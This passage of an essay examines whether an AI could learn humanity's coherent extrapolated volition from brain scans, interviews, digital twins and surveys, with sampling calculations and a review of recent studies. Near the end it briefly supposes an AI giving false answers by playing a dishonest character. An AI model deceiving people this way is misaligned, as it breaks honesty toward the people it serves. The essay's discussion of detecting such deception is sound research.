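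Mistakes can supply the missing information. Under an assumption called *Boltzmann rationality*, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the rate of mistakes shows how much they care. The paper derives general guarantees from this assumption but notes that real people do not satisfy it, because they would have to know the value of every option perfectly.

Predicting what somebody would do in new conditions is harder still. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows how two treatments affect ordinary patients but must now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models of the disease fit all of the AI's observed behaviour but imply opposite treatments for the new patients. The paper shows that behaviour can sometimes rule out some of an agent's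 possible decisions in a new environment, but often cannot single out one. This result assumes that the agent is competent and chooses optimally, and people are unlikely to be easier to predict. CEV needs predictions about a Fred who has studied for fifty years, which is far from anything he has done.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a simple proof that more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive of records about Fred but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only the archive must behave the same way in both worlds. Its chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds add up to at most 100 per cent, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time. Another million messages like those already in the archive would not change this, but a different kind of evidence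 might.

### What a scan would add

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which two exactly opposite rewards lead to the same action, so looking inside somebody's head would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet and the hands are compared. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence convinces her that he will.

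The processes behind the call are different. The Alice who wants money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The Alice who wants Bob estimates it from his manner and calls if it is below a half. A scan could show which process she was using. An observer could also find out by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but sometimes nobody will have seen her in a situation that reveals the difference.

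A scan records the brain's machinery but not what each part represents. To interpret Alice's brain, the AI would have to work out that a certain pattern of activity represents her chance of winning. It could probably do so by checking whether the pattern changed with the cards or with Bob's expression. Working out what she values is harder. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) reports that neuroscientists have found neurons in primates whose firing rates track how valuable each available action seems, and that in some situations the primate takes the action with the highest rate. A scan of Fred's brain might show such neurons firing faster for tea. If the firing rate represents liking, Fred is rational, but if it represents dislike, he is perverse. It is very reasonable to assume that it represents liking, but this is still an assumption, because the wiring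 is the same either way.

Armstrong argues that knowing a machine's whole program does not settle what it values. His example is a machine that starts by repeatedly pressing the first of two buttons and changes buttons each time somebody presses a switch. It might value pressing the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It might value pressing the second, so that the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch might simply change its tastes. The program is consistent with all three interpretations. One reader suggested that biology could help choose between them, because a switch that reduced an animal's evolutionary fitness would have damaged the animal. But an AI that used this test would be assuming that people value whatever increases their evolutionary fitness, which people who use contraception might dispute.

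Muehlhauser and Helm suggest a way to identify values in the brain. People have at least two systems for valuing things. One repeats whatever worked before, and the other considers goals and consequences. Competition between them may cause inconsistent choices. If so, each person may have something like a "hidden" utility function in the goal-directed system, which researchers could extract directly. A scan might well find the two systems, but Muehlhauser and Helm prefer the goal-directed one because they expect people to endorse it on reflection, and that is a normative assumption too. Relying on that system would also give the wrong answer about Fred, because his plan to kill Steve is deliberate and goal-directed.

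There may be no single hidden function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that human behaviour approximately maximises anything, and argues that people construct their preferences. If Fred has no view on the rights of machines until somebody asks him, a brain scan taken before then would show only what he would use to form that view.

### Hypothetical behaviour

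A scan could also help an AI predict what people would do in situations they have never faced. In an online debate about CEV, one participant argued that this benefit is all a scan could add and that it should not count for much. Researchers can already measure what people value by offering them trade-offs and asking them questions. A perfect scanner would explain how the brain produces those values but would not reveal different ones.

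The debate was about people who say they want humanity to die out. A defender of CEV expected a scanner to show that they were lying or joking. The critic asked him to imagine someone who has sincerely held this view all their life, but whose scan shows that they would care about it less under certain conditions. They have almost never been in those conditions, or their behaviour would already have shown the change. The critic asked why their behaviour in those conditions should reveal their "true values" when their lifelong behaviour does not. There are probably other conditions under which they would hold the view more strongly.

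The defender replied that values depend on knowledge, and illustrated this with a version of Yudkowsky's story about the diamond and the two boxes. CEV is defined by hypothetical conditions, so the fact that a scan reveals only hypothetical behaviour is not an objection. If anything, the critic's point is the best reason to scan people, because nobody could give eight billion people fifty years of education to find out what they would think afterwards.

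The defender has not said which hypothetical conditions count. Fred would want different things after a year in a library, a year in a cult or a blow to the head, and a perfect model of his brain would predict all of them equally well. CEV chooses between them partly by what sort of person Fred wishes to be. A scan can help the AI work out what he wishes, but it cannot establish that his wish is the right basis for choosing. An AI could also predict hypothetical behaviour without a scan, as de Font-Reaulx does with the scorpion, though less accurately when the conditions are very strange.

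### What people say about themselves

People could tell the AI what they value, but they do not always know. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a 2005 experiment in which men saw photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked him to explain his choice. Very few men noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One said "I like her smile", although the woman he had chosen looked solemn. Muehlhauser and Helm also describe a patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. Researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere only, and he got up and walked away. When they asked why, he answered with his left hemisphere that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

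These cases show that people can sincerely invent reasons for what they do, but they are weaker evidence that people don't know what they want. A man who has looked at two strangers for a few seconds may hardly prefer either one, but he could still be right that he wants his children to be safe. The experiments do suggest one advantage of a scan, which might show whether a person's explanation came from the process that produced the choice or from a separate one that makes up plausible stories.

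To learn from what people say, an AI also needs a model of how their answers relate to their values. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) study this in systems that infer a reward from people's choices between pairs of alternatives. If the model of how people choose is poor, the system can misestimate the reward. The usual remedy is a better model, but they tested whether they could influence people to express their preferences in the way the model expects. This may be harmless when somebody is teaching a machine a simple task. An AI trying to find out what Fred thinks about killing should be much more careful about influencing him, because he might come to hold the view that was easiest to express.

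The former software tester who doubted the brain-scan proposal wanted the AI to defer to people's own answers for a long time. If the AI scanned him and announced that he really wanted to kill his father and sleep with his mother, and he denied it, either the AI would know him better than he knew himself or it would have a bug. He asked how anyone could tell which. He thought the AI should question people for at least the first ten thousand scans or so, and that nobody should trust a CEV based on scans without decades of evidence that scanning worked better than introspection.

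Another participant answered that programmers should rely on theory to make the AI correct and test it only where they can. The tester took this to mean building an AI that was provably a good scientist, letting it work out the neuroscience, and checking a sample of its results. He called that "actually a pretty good argument". The argument works for claims that lead to predictions. If the AI says that Fred will turn down a job next month, or will regret a quarrel once he learns what Steve really said, people can check whether he does, but no such test would show that his regret reflects his values better than his anger did.

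To check the AI's interpretation of Fred's scan, people would have to compare it with what Fred says after he has had time to think, and with what he keeps saying later. The AI could treat Fred as honest but sometimes mistaken, and use the scan to find out when he is mistaken. It would need many such comparisons before it could interpret the scans of people it had not questioned. An AI that relied on scans to learn human values would therefore have to start by talking with people at length.

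## What present methods recover about a person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI interviewer that questioned 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The interviewer asked for their life stories and their views on society, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The researchers then gave each transcript to a large language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own.

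Experiments like this can't test CEV itself, because nobody knows what anyone's extrapolated volition is, but they show how much an AI can currently learn about a person without measuring their brain. Neuroscientists have meanwhile been finding out how much they can learn from brain measurements.

### Two hours of conversation

The main test used the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about subjects such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. The researchers hid each person's answers from the model and dropped questions that overlapped heavily with the interview. They also asked participants the same questions again two weeks later to see how consistent their answers were.

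The best-known result, from the study's first version in 2024, is that the imitations were 85 per cent accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is the imitations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, not the share of questions the imitations got right. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported these raw scores. The last column shows each score divided by 79.5.

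| Source of the answers | Matches the person's first answer | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, every time | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

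A program that always gave the most common answer would use no information about any individual, yet it would score 75 per cent in the last column. A more informative measure is how many of the 20 points remaining above that program's raw score the model gains. With demographic details such as age and political party, the model gains about one point. With the interview it gains half of the 20 points, and with the interview and survey together it gains two-thirds.

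When the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. In the full interviews, participants stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave information from which the model could infer the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

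Interviewing people did not help the model predict their choices about money. The participants played five economic games for real stakes, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.29 on average when it had the interview and survey, and by 0.27 when it had only demographic details. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21.

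The imitations erred towards the choice that earned the most money. This isn't necessarily a step towards what people would want if they thought more clearly, because a person who shares money with a stranger may not be making a mistake, and might share just as much after fifty years of reflection.

### Averages and individuals

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that imitates a particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

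Accuracy in this experiment meant closeness on the answer scale. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only the person's demographic details scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy beyond demographic details. They helped somewhat in telling people apart. The average correlation between twins and people (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.20 with all the answers and 0.145 with demographic details alone. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a separate analysis of the same twins in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographic details and 0.757 with 500 answers.

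These scores can be high without any knowledge of the individual because people often give similar answers. If almost everyone picks 4, 5 or 6, then predicting 5 for everybody is rarely off by more than 1. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared language models with simply predicting the average answer of the other participants. The average scored higher in all four public datasets they tested, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

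Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how far each person's answer lay from the average. In one dataset the same people had answered the same questions about four weeks apart, which made it possible to divide up the variation:

- 38.8 per cent was noise that changed between the two occasions
- 6.4 per cent was a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people
- 54.8 per cent was stable and specific to the question, as when somebody likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander

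The last part is most of what makes a person's answers their own, and the language model recovered about a tenth of it. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent, so it was at least partly predictable. Newer models did no better in the main comparison, and training models on people's answers made them worse at this task.

This looks hard to reconcile with the results of Park and colleagues, whose imitations clearly did better than guessing the most common answer. Much of the difference may come from the questions the two projects asked. A model can infer a lot about someone's attitudes to religion or government from a life story and a set of survey answers, but little about how they will react to an unfamiliar advertisement. Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast in their data. Their model recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific variation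 on ten questions about support for policies, but less than a hundredth on the other 29 questions. The two projects also used different models and measures, so nobody can yet say how much each difference contributed.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and estimates how groups of Europeans answer surveys, without interviews or individual training records. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups about 84 per cent of the time.

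CEV concerns the volition of a population, so good group estimates would give an AI part of what it needs. But the AI also has to know how widely people differ, and present models underestimate this. In three of Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, the model's answers to a typical question varied about half to two-thirds as much as people's did. An AI that consulted eight billion such twins would overestimate how much people agree, and might mistake the model's uniformity for coherence. It would be most likely to miss unusual objections.

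In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and surveys reduced this problem, raising the variation in the imitations' answers from 70 to 87 per cent of the human level. However, a model can get better at reproducing the spread of opinion while getting worse at distinguishing individuals. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, extra training raised the variation in a model's answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human level but cut its ability to recover individual differences by more than half.

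Low average error can mislead in the same way when a model infers someone's personality from their writing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' estimates stayed close to their guesses for people in general, with clear exceptions only for certain models and traits. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that predicting answers researchers already have does not show how many people the researchers could stop asking.

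### Predicting choices

Surveys record what people say. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers trained an existing language model on data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made more than 10 million choices. They kept back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

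Centaur predicted these new participants' behaviour better than the base language model did, and better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. On average, it assigned a probability of roughly 64 per cent to the choices people made, compared with 56 per cent for the base model. It could also predict people's choices after some changes to the experiments. For example, its training included a game in which spaceships look for treasure on other planets, and its predictions still worked when the game used magic carpets instead. It also did better than the base model on logic problems, although its training included no logic experiments.

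Centaur is usually given a participant's earlier choices in an experiment before it predicts the next one. Generating a whole series of choices by itself is harder, because its mistakes can affect later choices. Binz and colleagues tested this in three experiments and found that Centaur's behaviour resembled people's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports systematic differences from human data when Centaur acts independently. Extrapolating a volition is more like the harder task, since the model would have to run through Fred's fifty years of reflection without anyone correcting it.

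*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing how the mind produces it. This hardly matters for predicting the next choice in a familiar experiment, but it matters more when an AI has to predict a Fred with new knowledge and less hatred, because a pattern in his past behaviour might break once its causes changed. Centaur can go somewhat beyond its data, as its success with magic carpets and logic problems shows, but those are small departures from it. Even a perfect predictor would leave open which of Fred's choices express his values, as the problem of planners and rewards shows.

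The researchers said their data had neglected individual differences. They addressed this in a larger dataset, Psych-201, which covers 208,021 participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* to test whether language models predicted people better when given details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis. The effect was close to zero for every model, and sometimes slightly negative.

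None of these experiments measured considered values, meaning the values people would hold after learning more and thinking for a long time. Park and colleagues' two-week retest measured how stable people's answers were, not how well people had thought about them. Someone who has never considered what rights a machine should have might give the same hasty answer twice.

### Recording a living brain

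Methods that leave people unharmed show brain activity only coarsely. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, can follow activity across the whole brain. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) states that neither can pick out individual neurons or their electrical pulses.

Coarse recordings still contain information about what a person is doing. Binz and colleagues took fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the treasure game, and tested whether they could predict the activity of each brain region from the activity inside Centaur at the same point in the game. Centaur gave better predictions than the language model it came from, although its training had included no brain data. Its advantage was slight when the researchers repeated the test with five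 people who had each read 1,000 short sentences.

In the treasure game, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each person and each brain region, using two blocks of that person's recordings and testing on a third. They therefore did not test whether a model fitted to one brain would work on another. If it wouldn't work, an AI using this method would have to record everyone individually, which would take time even with a harmless scanner.

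Decoding runs in the opposite direction, from brain activity to what a person is seeing, hearing or reading. It would be a serious intrusion if it worked well on unwilling people. But a decoder that recovered every sentence Fred read would not reveal whether he agreed with any of them. To learn that, researchers would have to record his brain activity while he considered each sentence, and they would learn which patterns meant agreement by asking him.

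Researchers can record single neurons only by opening the skull or working with small, transparent animals. Electrodes in the brain can record hundreds to thousands of neurons. Optical methods, which make active neurons glow, have followed about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, roughly one per cent of those in the animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no organism in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons individually at the same time. In humans, single-neuron recordings take place only in hospitals and cover very small areas.

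### Mapping the wiring

*Connectomics* maps neurons and the synapses that connect them. It shows far more detail than recording does, but it needs dead tissue. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with an electron microscope. Computers then trace each neuron from one slice to the next. Newer methods that use X-rays or swell the tissue before imaging may be faster, but they also need preserved tissue.

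*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest human sample mapped in this way, about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Surgeons removed the healthy-looking tissue from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a damaged area beneath it. The researchers cut the sample into 5,019 slices and collected 1.4 petabytes of images. Their map contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The sample is roughly one-millionth of a brain, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*.

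The map still contains many errors. When people checked 104 of the neurons by hand, each needed about 760 corrections, mostly to rejoin pieces the software had left separate. The software also missed 11 per cent of the synapses that excite other neurons and 35 per cent of those that inhibit them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that more recent AI methods have cut the main kinds of error at least tenfold.

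The MICrONS project published a similar map of a mouse's visual cortex in 2025. It covers a cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, and includes about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Complete maps exist only for much smaller animals, including a worm and the adult fruit fly. Models based on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted how some of its feeding and grooming circuits work.

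A wiring map lacks much of the information needed to build a working model of a brain. Electron microscopy reveals little about which chemicals a synapse uses, which receptors receive them, or which channels make a neuron easier or harder to activate, all of which affect how strongly one neuron influences another. The map also omits the neurons' activity and the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Zanichelli and colleagues describe working out a brain's function from its structure as an unsolved problem. So even with a perfect map of Fred's wiring, no one could currently run a model of Fred and ask it about Steve.

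Their report also explains why an imitation built from a person's words falls short of such a model. A language model trained on a man's diary may copy his style and opinions convincingly, but when asked about a childhood memory he never wrote down, it will probably invent one. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

This would not matter for a question as easy as the one about the asteroid. But if a forgotten humiliation still affects how Fred would respond to an argument about punishment, his diary might not reveal that either.

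### The data for eight billion brains

The human sample gives a rough idea of what full-population scanning would involve with today's methods. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At 1.4 petabytes for each of those, the total is

1.4 × 10^15 bytes × 1.2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 bytes,

or 1.7 zettabytes for one brain. Storing that would take 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives. For 8.2 billion people, it comes to

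1.7 × 10^21 bytes × 8.2 × 10^9 ≈ 1.4 × 10^31 bytes.

Zanichelli and colleagues give a slightly higher estimate for a single human brain, 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. They also report compression methods that can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave about 10^29 bytes for everyone's brains.

Imaging would be slow as well. *On human nanoscale synaptome* reports that five microscopes took almost six months to image a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At that rate, they would need about 600,000 years to image one human brain. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, tracing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

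These figures describe today's method and set no limit on what a superintelligence could do. Most of the data consists of images that nobody would need once a computer had extracted the wiring. If each synapse took 100 bytes to describe, the 150 million in the human sample would fit into 15 gigabytes, about a hundred-thousandth of the space the images take up. A whole brain would then need about 18 petabytes, though this leaves out much of the chemistry. Matter can also hold the information compactly, since a human brain already does.

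The calculation rules out destructive scanning, which nobody should want anyway because it would be harmful even with better storage. The calculation doesn't show whether a future AI could build nanoscale devices that record a living brain, or whether it would need them.

### If powerful AI comes first

In 2010, Tim Tyler asked Goertzel what would happen if intelligent machines arrived before the scanners. Since then, researchers have mapped about a millionth of a human brain at the level of synapses, and AI has become able to interview people for two hours and then imitate them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's inner workings.

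The timing objection is strong against any plan in which humans scan brains, work out what humanity would want and only then build a powerful AI, but it is weaker if the AI does the neuroscience. AI has already made tracing neurons cheaper, and more capable systems would presumably speed up the rest of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues think mapping a mammal's brain after death is difficult but faces no fundamental limit, while they expect severe physical constraints on recording every neuron in a living one. An AI that had to wait for its own scanners would still need an acceptable way to behave in the meantime.

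Other people argue that society should develop neurotechnology faster because it is critical for alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. One of their arguments is that researchers need to know what deception is to find out whether an AI is deceiving someone. The concept comes from human minds, so the best way to check a definition of it might be to see whether it picks out the right processes in human brains.

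A critic of this argument replied that a behavioural definition may be enough. Suppose an AI gives false answers because something in the conversation led it to play a dishonest character. It may have no beliefs or intentions like those of a human liar, so a test based on liars' brains could miss it, but people would still want to prevent the false answers.

The case for neuroscience is stronger when the goal is CEV, because CEV depends on what human minds are like. One long-standing advocate saw CEV as applied neuroscience and expected researchers to draft a set of human-friendly values from studies of the brain before human-level AI was close. The advocate now thinks the field did not take this approach. More recent proposals tend to rely on a superintelligent AI to work out how human minds function. The advocate also stressed that better instruments would not be enough without better theories.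 This fits the state of connectomics, where maps are improving faster than researchers' ability to interpret them.

If the advocates are right, studying brains would help, and perhaps it should start early. But such research could begin with volunteers, so this argument doesn't support scanning everyone.

### What a more capable system could do

The experiments on imitation give a minimum for what an AI can learn from people's words, because a better system could use the same evidence at least as well. Current systems seem to leave much of that evidence unused. Ahn and colleagues applied a simple statistical method to the records behind one set of twins, and it explained 15 per cent of the variation between people on each question, compared with 5 per cent for the language model. Unlike the language model, the statistical method could learn from other participants' answers to the same questions,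 but an AI that could survey some people would have that advantage too.

More capable models are not always better at imitating people. Binz and colleagues compared base language models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions further trained as assistants. The base models predicted human behaviour better, and in one family of models the gap grew with each new generation. This may be because developers train assistants to reason correctly, and people often reason badly. A superintelligence could presumably reason well and still model people who don't, but its developers would need to test this. Centaur's additional training improved its predictions on new tasks, so the problem is probably not permanent.

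A more capable system still could not recover facts about Fred that left no trace in its evidence. It might also fail to predict how his answers change from month to month, though CEV could often ignore those changes.

Present experiments provide the least evidence about extrapolation itself. Researchers could test it somewhat more directly by having an AI predict what volunteers will think about an unfamiliar moral question after a year of study and argument, then comparing the predictions with the volunteers' actual conclusions. Success would show that the AI could predict the results of one year of reflection under one set of conditions, while CEV might require predicting the results of fifty years under conditions that nobody has lived through.

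## Studying everyone or a sample

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is about what a population would want, so it may be possible to estimate it from a sample, as pollsters do with a country's opinions. People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if the AI could not model people without creating new people. Part of his reply in the 2004 essay was that an AI might predict some of humanity's shared wishes much more reliably than any one person's. For instance, it might be 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on some proposition, and that might be precise enough to act on.

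### How many people

Yudkowsky did not say how many people the AI would have to study, but the standard formula for opinion polls gives an answer. Suppose that 80 per cent of people really would agree, that the AI draws people at random from everyone alive, and that it extrapolates each of them without error. The number it needs is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the true share (0.8), e is the margin of error (0.02), and z is the value for 99 per cent confidence (2.576). The required sample is about 2,654 people.

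A sample's accuracy depends on how many people are in it. The formula doesn't include population size, which hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of the population. A sample of 2,654 people would therefore be enough for Belgium or for all 8.2 billion of us.

Drawing people at random is hard because some will refuse. Suppose a tenth of humanity would refuse, and only half of those people would agree with the proposition. The share who agree among everyone else would then be 83 per cent. The AI's estimate would settle at that figure, which is outside the range, however many willing people it studied.

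### What misreading does

The AI will also get some people wrong. Suppose it misreads 15 per cent of them, taking agreement for disagreement and the reverse equally often. It will count 85 per cent of those who agree and 15 per cent of those who don't, so the share that appears to agree is

0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71

An AI that knows its error rate can run this calculation backwards and recover the 80 per cent. It needs more people to do so, because the errors add noise:

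| People misread | Share that appears to agree | People needed if the AI knows the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2,654 |
| 5% | 77% | about 3,630 |
| 15% | 71% | about 6,970 |
| 30% | 62% | about 24,400 |

An AI that does not know it is misreading people will settle on 71 per cent, and will grow more confident in that figure as it studies more people. It would still get 71 per cent if it studied all 8.2 billion. A rough idea of the error rate is not enough to fix this. If the AI put the rate at 12 per cent when it was really 15, it would arrive at 77.6 per cent, which is also outside the range.

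More accurate readings can therefore matter more than a larger sample. To improve its readings, the AI might interview 7,000 people and examine some of them much more thoroughly, perhaps by scanning volunteers, to see how often the interviews had misled it. Estimating a 15 per cent error rate to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 1,200 close examinations. This assumes that the close examinations are right, which is a large assumption because nobody's extrapolated volition is known, so there is nothing to check them against. Still, it suggests that if scans are worthwhile at all, it would make sense to scan about a thousand people before considering billions.

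### Rare and intense objections

In CEV, the strength of a preference counts as well as the percentage of people who hold it, so a strong minority preference can counter a weak majority one. A sample of 2,654 people would include about 265 members of a 10 per cent minority, which is easily enough to represent them, but it would represent much smaller groups poorly.

Suppose 80 per cent of people would mildly like a change, and one in a million would find it unbearable. That is about 8,200 objectors worldwide, perhaps a small religious community or the patients with some rare disease. If each supporter's wish has a strength of 1 and each objector's a strength of 1,000,000, the average over all humanity is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the objections outweigh the support. But a sample of 2,654 people has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including even one objector, so almost every such sample would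 show solid support. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the AI would need to sample about three million people, and one objector might not be typical of the rest.

Adding up strengths in this way is only an illustration, because Yudkowsky gave no formula. He did want it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it, so missing an objection is more serious than missing enthusiasm. Later in the essay, however, he came to see his rules about coherence as features of a pleasant world that CEV might choose. He would put them in the initial dynamic only if they did not make the dynamic too hard to improve. If the initial dynamic counted only the number of people on each side, a sample would settle most questions, and the 8,200 would be outvoted whether or not the AI had found them.

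A sample is less likely to miss rare wisdom than rare objections. One reader of the essay suggested that the best vision of the future might belong to a few unusual people. Yudkowsky answered that the extrapolation is supposed to find whatever most people would come to want once they were wise enough. If a rare insight would eventually convince ordinary people, it should turn up when the AI extrapolates ordinary people. But an objection that comes from someone's own illness or faith may never become anyone else's, so a sample that leaves that person out could miss it.

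Other people can still care about harm to a small group. The extrapolation gives people more knowledge, and most would probably stop wanting a mild improvement if they learned that it would ruin 8,200 lives. The AI may not need to count the objectors' wishes one by one, as long as it knows that they exist and what the change would do to them.

### Looking for the people a sample misses

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a group like this. An AI could instead read medical registers, religious law, court cases and the newsletters of small associations, and talk to a few dozen members of each group it was worried about. It could also publish a proposal and ask for objections, since people who find something unbearable have a strong reason to answer. Even the crude alternative of three million conversations would involve less than 0.04 per cent of humanity.

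Such a search can fail because some people would object only after learning more, so they cannot come forward now and nothing in their records identifies them. A general model of how people vary could help. An AI that understood how faith, illness and upbringing make things unbearable might predict objections from people it had never studied, much as de Font-Reaulx predicts how Macron's cousin feels about scorpions. Yudkowsky considered relying on such a model, but only as a fallback. If extrapolating real people gave an unacceptable result, the programmers might extrapolate an "idealized generic human" or an imaginary civilisation of genetically varied people, and they should allow themselves about three attempts in all.

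A model learned mostly from ordinary cases is likely to be least reliable about unusual ones, and current language models already portray people as more alike than they are. It would be safer to use the model to suggest where objections might lie and then ask people. Neither method can guarantee that nobody has been overlooked. Only considering every person could do that, and even then the AI might learn about billions of them from existing records.

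### How alike people are

How well a few minds can represent the rest depends on how much human minds have in common. Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) argues that they share a great deal because of how complex traits evolve. Complex biological machinery needs many genes that work together. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, natural selection cannot favour B much until nearly everybody has A. The complex parts of the human brain should therefore be nearly universal.

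*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* disputes how much follows from this. It draws on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who accept that there has been too little time for new complex adaptations to evolve but argue that minor ones can spread fast and have powerful effects. One commenter raised a simpler objection that doesn't depend on recent evolution: nearly everyone has the machinery for pity, but the amount people feel varies enormously, and some psychopaths seem to feel none. Even if you know that someone can feel pity, you can't tell from that whether they will feel any for a particular person.

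Both sides can be right. Studying a few minds in depth might reveal what kinds of things people can value and how arguments change them. The AI would then need a larger and more varied sample to learn how strongly people feel and what their cultures have taught them.

Some supporters of CEV want to include even fewer people. In one online debate, a participant argued that if CEV is any use, it need not include even a representative sample, because a small group's extrapolated volition would contain respect for everybody else. They also thought a small trusted group would be safer than all of humanity. A critic replied that the group could be safer only if it would want different things from humanity as a whole, which would make it a poor guide to what humanity wants.

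Participants in the debate also distinguished a strong claim, that everyone's extrapolated volition is the same, from a weak one, that the volitions merely overlap. If the strong claim is true, the AI needs to study only Fred. If only the weak claim is true, Fred's volition contains everything in the overlap but also things that only he wants, and the AI can't tell them apart until it studies other people. Even if 2,654 randomly chosen people all shared a wish, the AI could be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 0.1 per cent of humanity lacked it, which could still be as many as nine million people.

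Another writer, who doubted that anyone could afford to record every brain on Earth, proposed extrapolating the scientific Nobel laureates instead. They would be an unrepresentative sample, since most have had careers in Western academia. One reader suggested choosing the group by lottery, which would return to the idea of a random sample. Another remarked that if studying a subset is a practical way to estimate what humanity wants, a competent AI can work that out for itself. The AI would then still be aiming at humanity's volition and using the subset only as evidence of it. Making the laureates' wishes the target instead would raise the question of whether everyone else has a right to be included.

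Critics at the other extreme think people's values differ too much for CEV to work. One claimed that no value would be common to everyone, however intelligent and well informed they became, because a well-informed psychopath would still be a psychopath. CEV does not require unanimity, so one psychopath does not refute it. Yudkowsky also expected hatreds to cancel out, since enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He may have been too hopeful. But if people disagree as deeply as the critic believes, a sample of a few hundred would reveal it, and scanning everyone else would only confirm that CEV has little to offer. The argument for looking beyond a sample is strongest when people nearly agree and a few strong objections could change the answer.

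### Generative social choice

*Social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, usually assumes a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the options. Participants describe their views in their own words, and the method produces a short list of statements that represents them.

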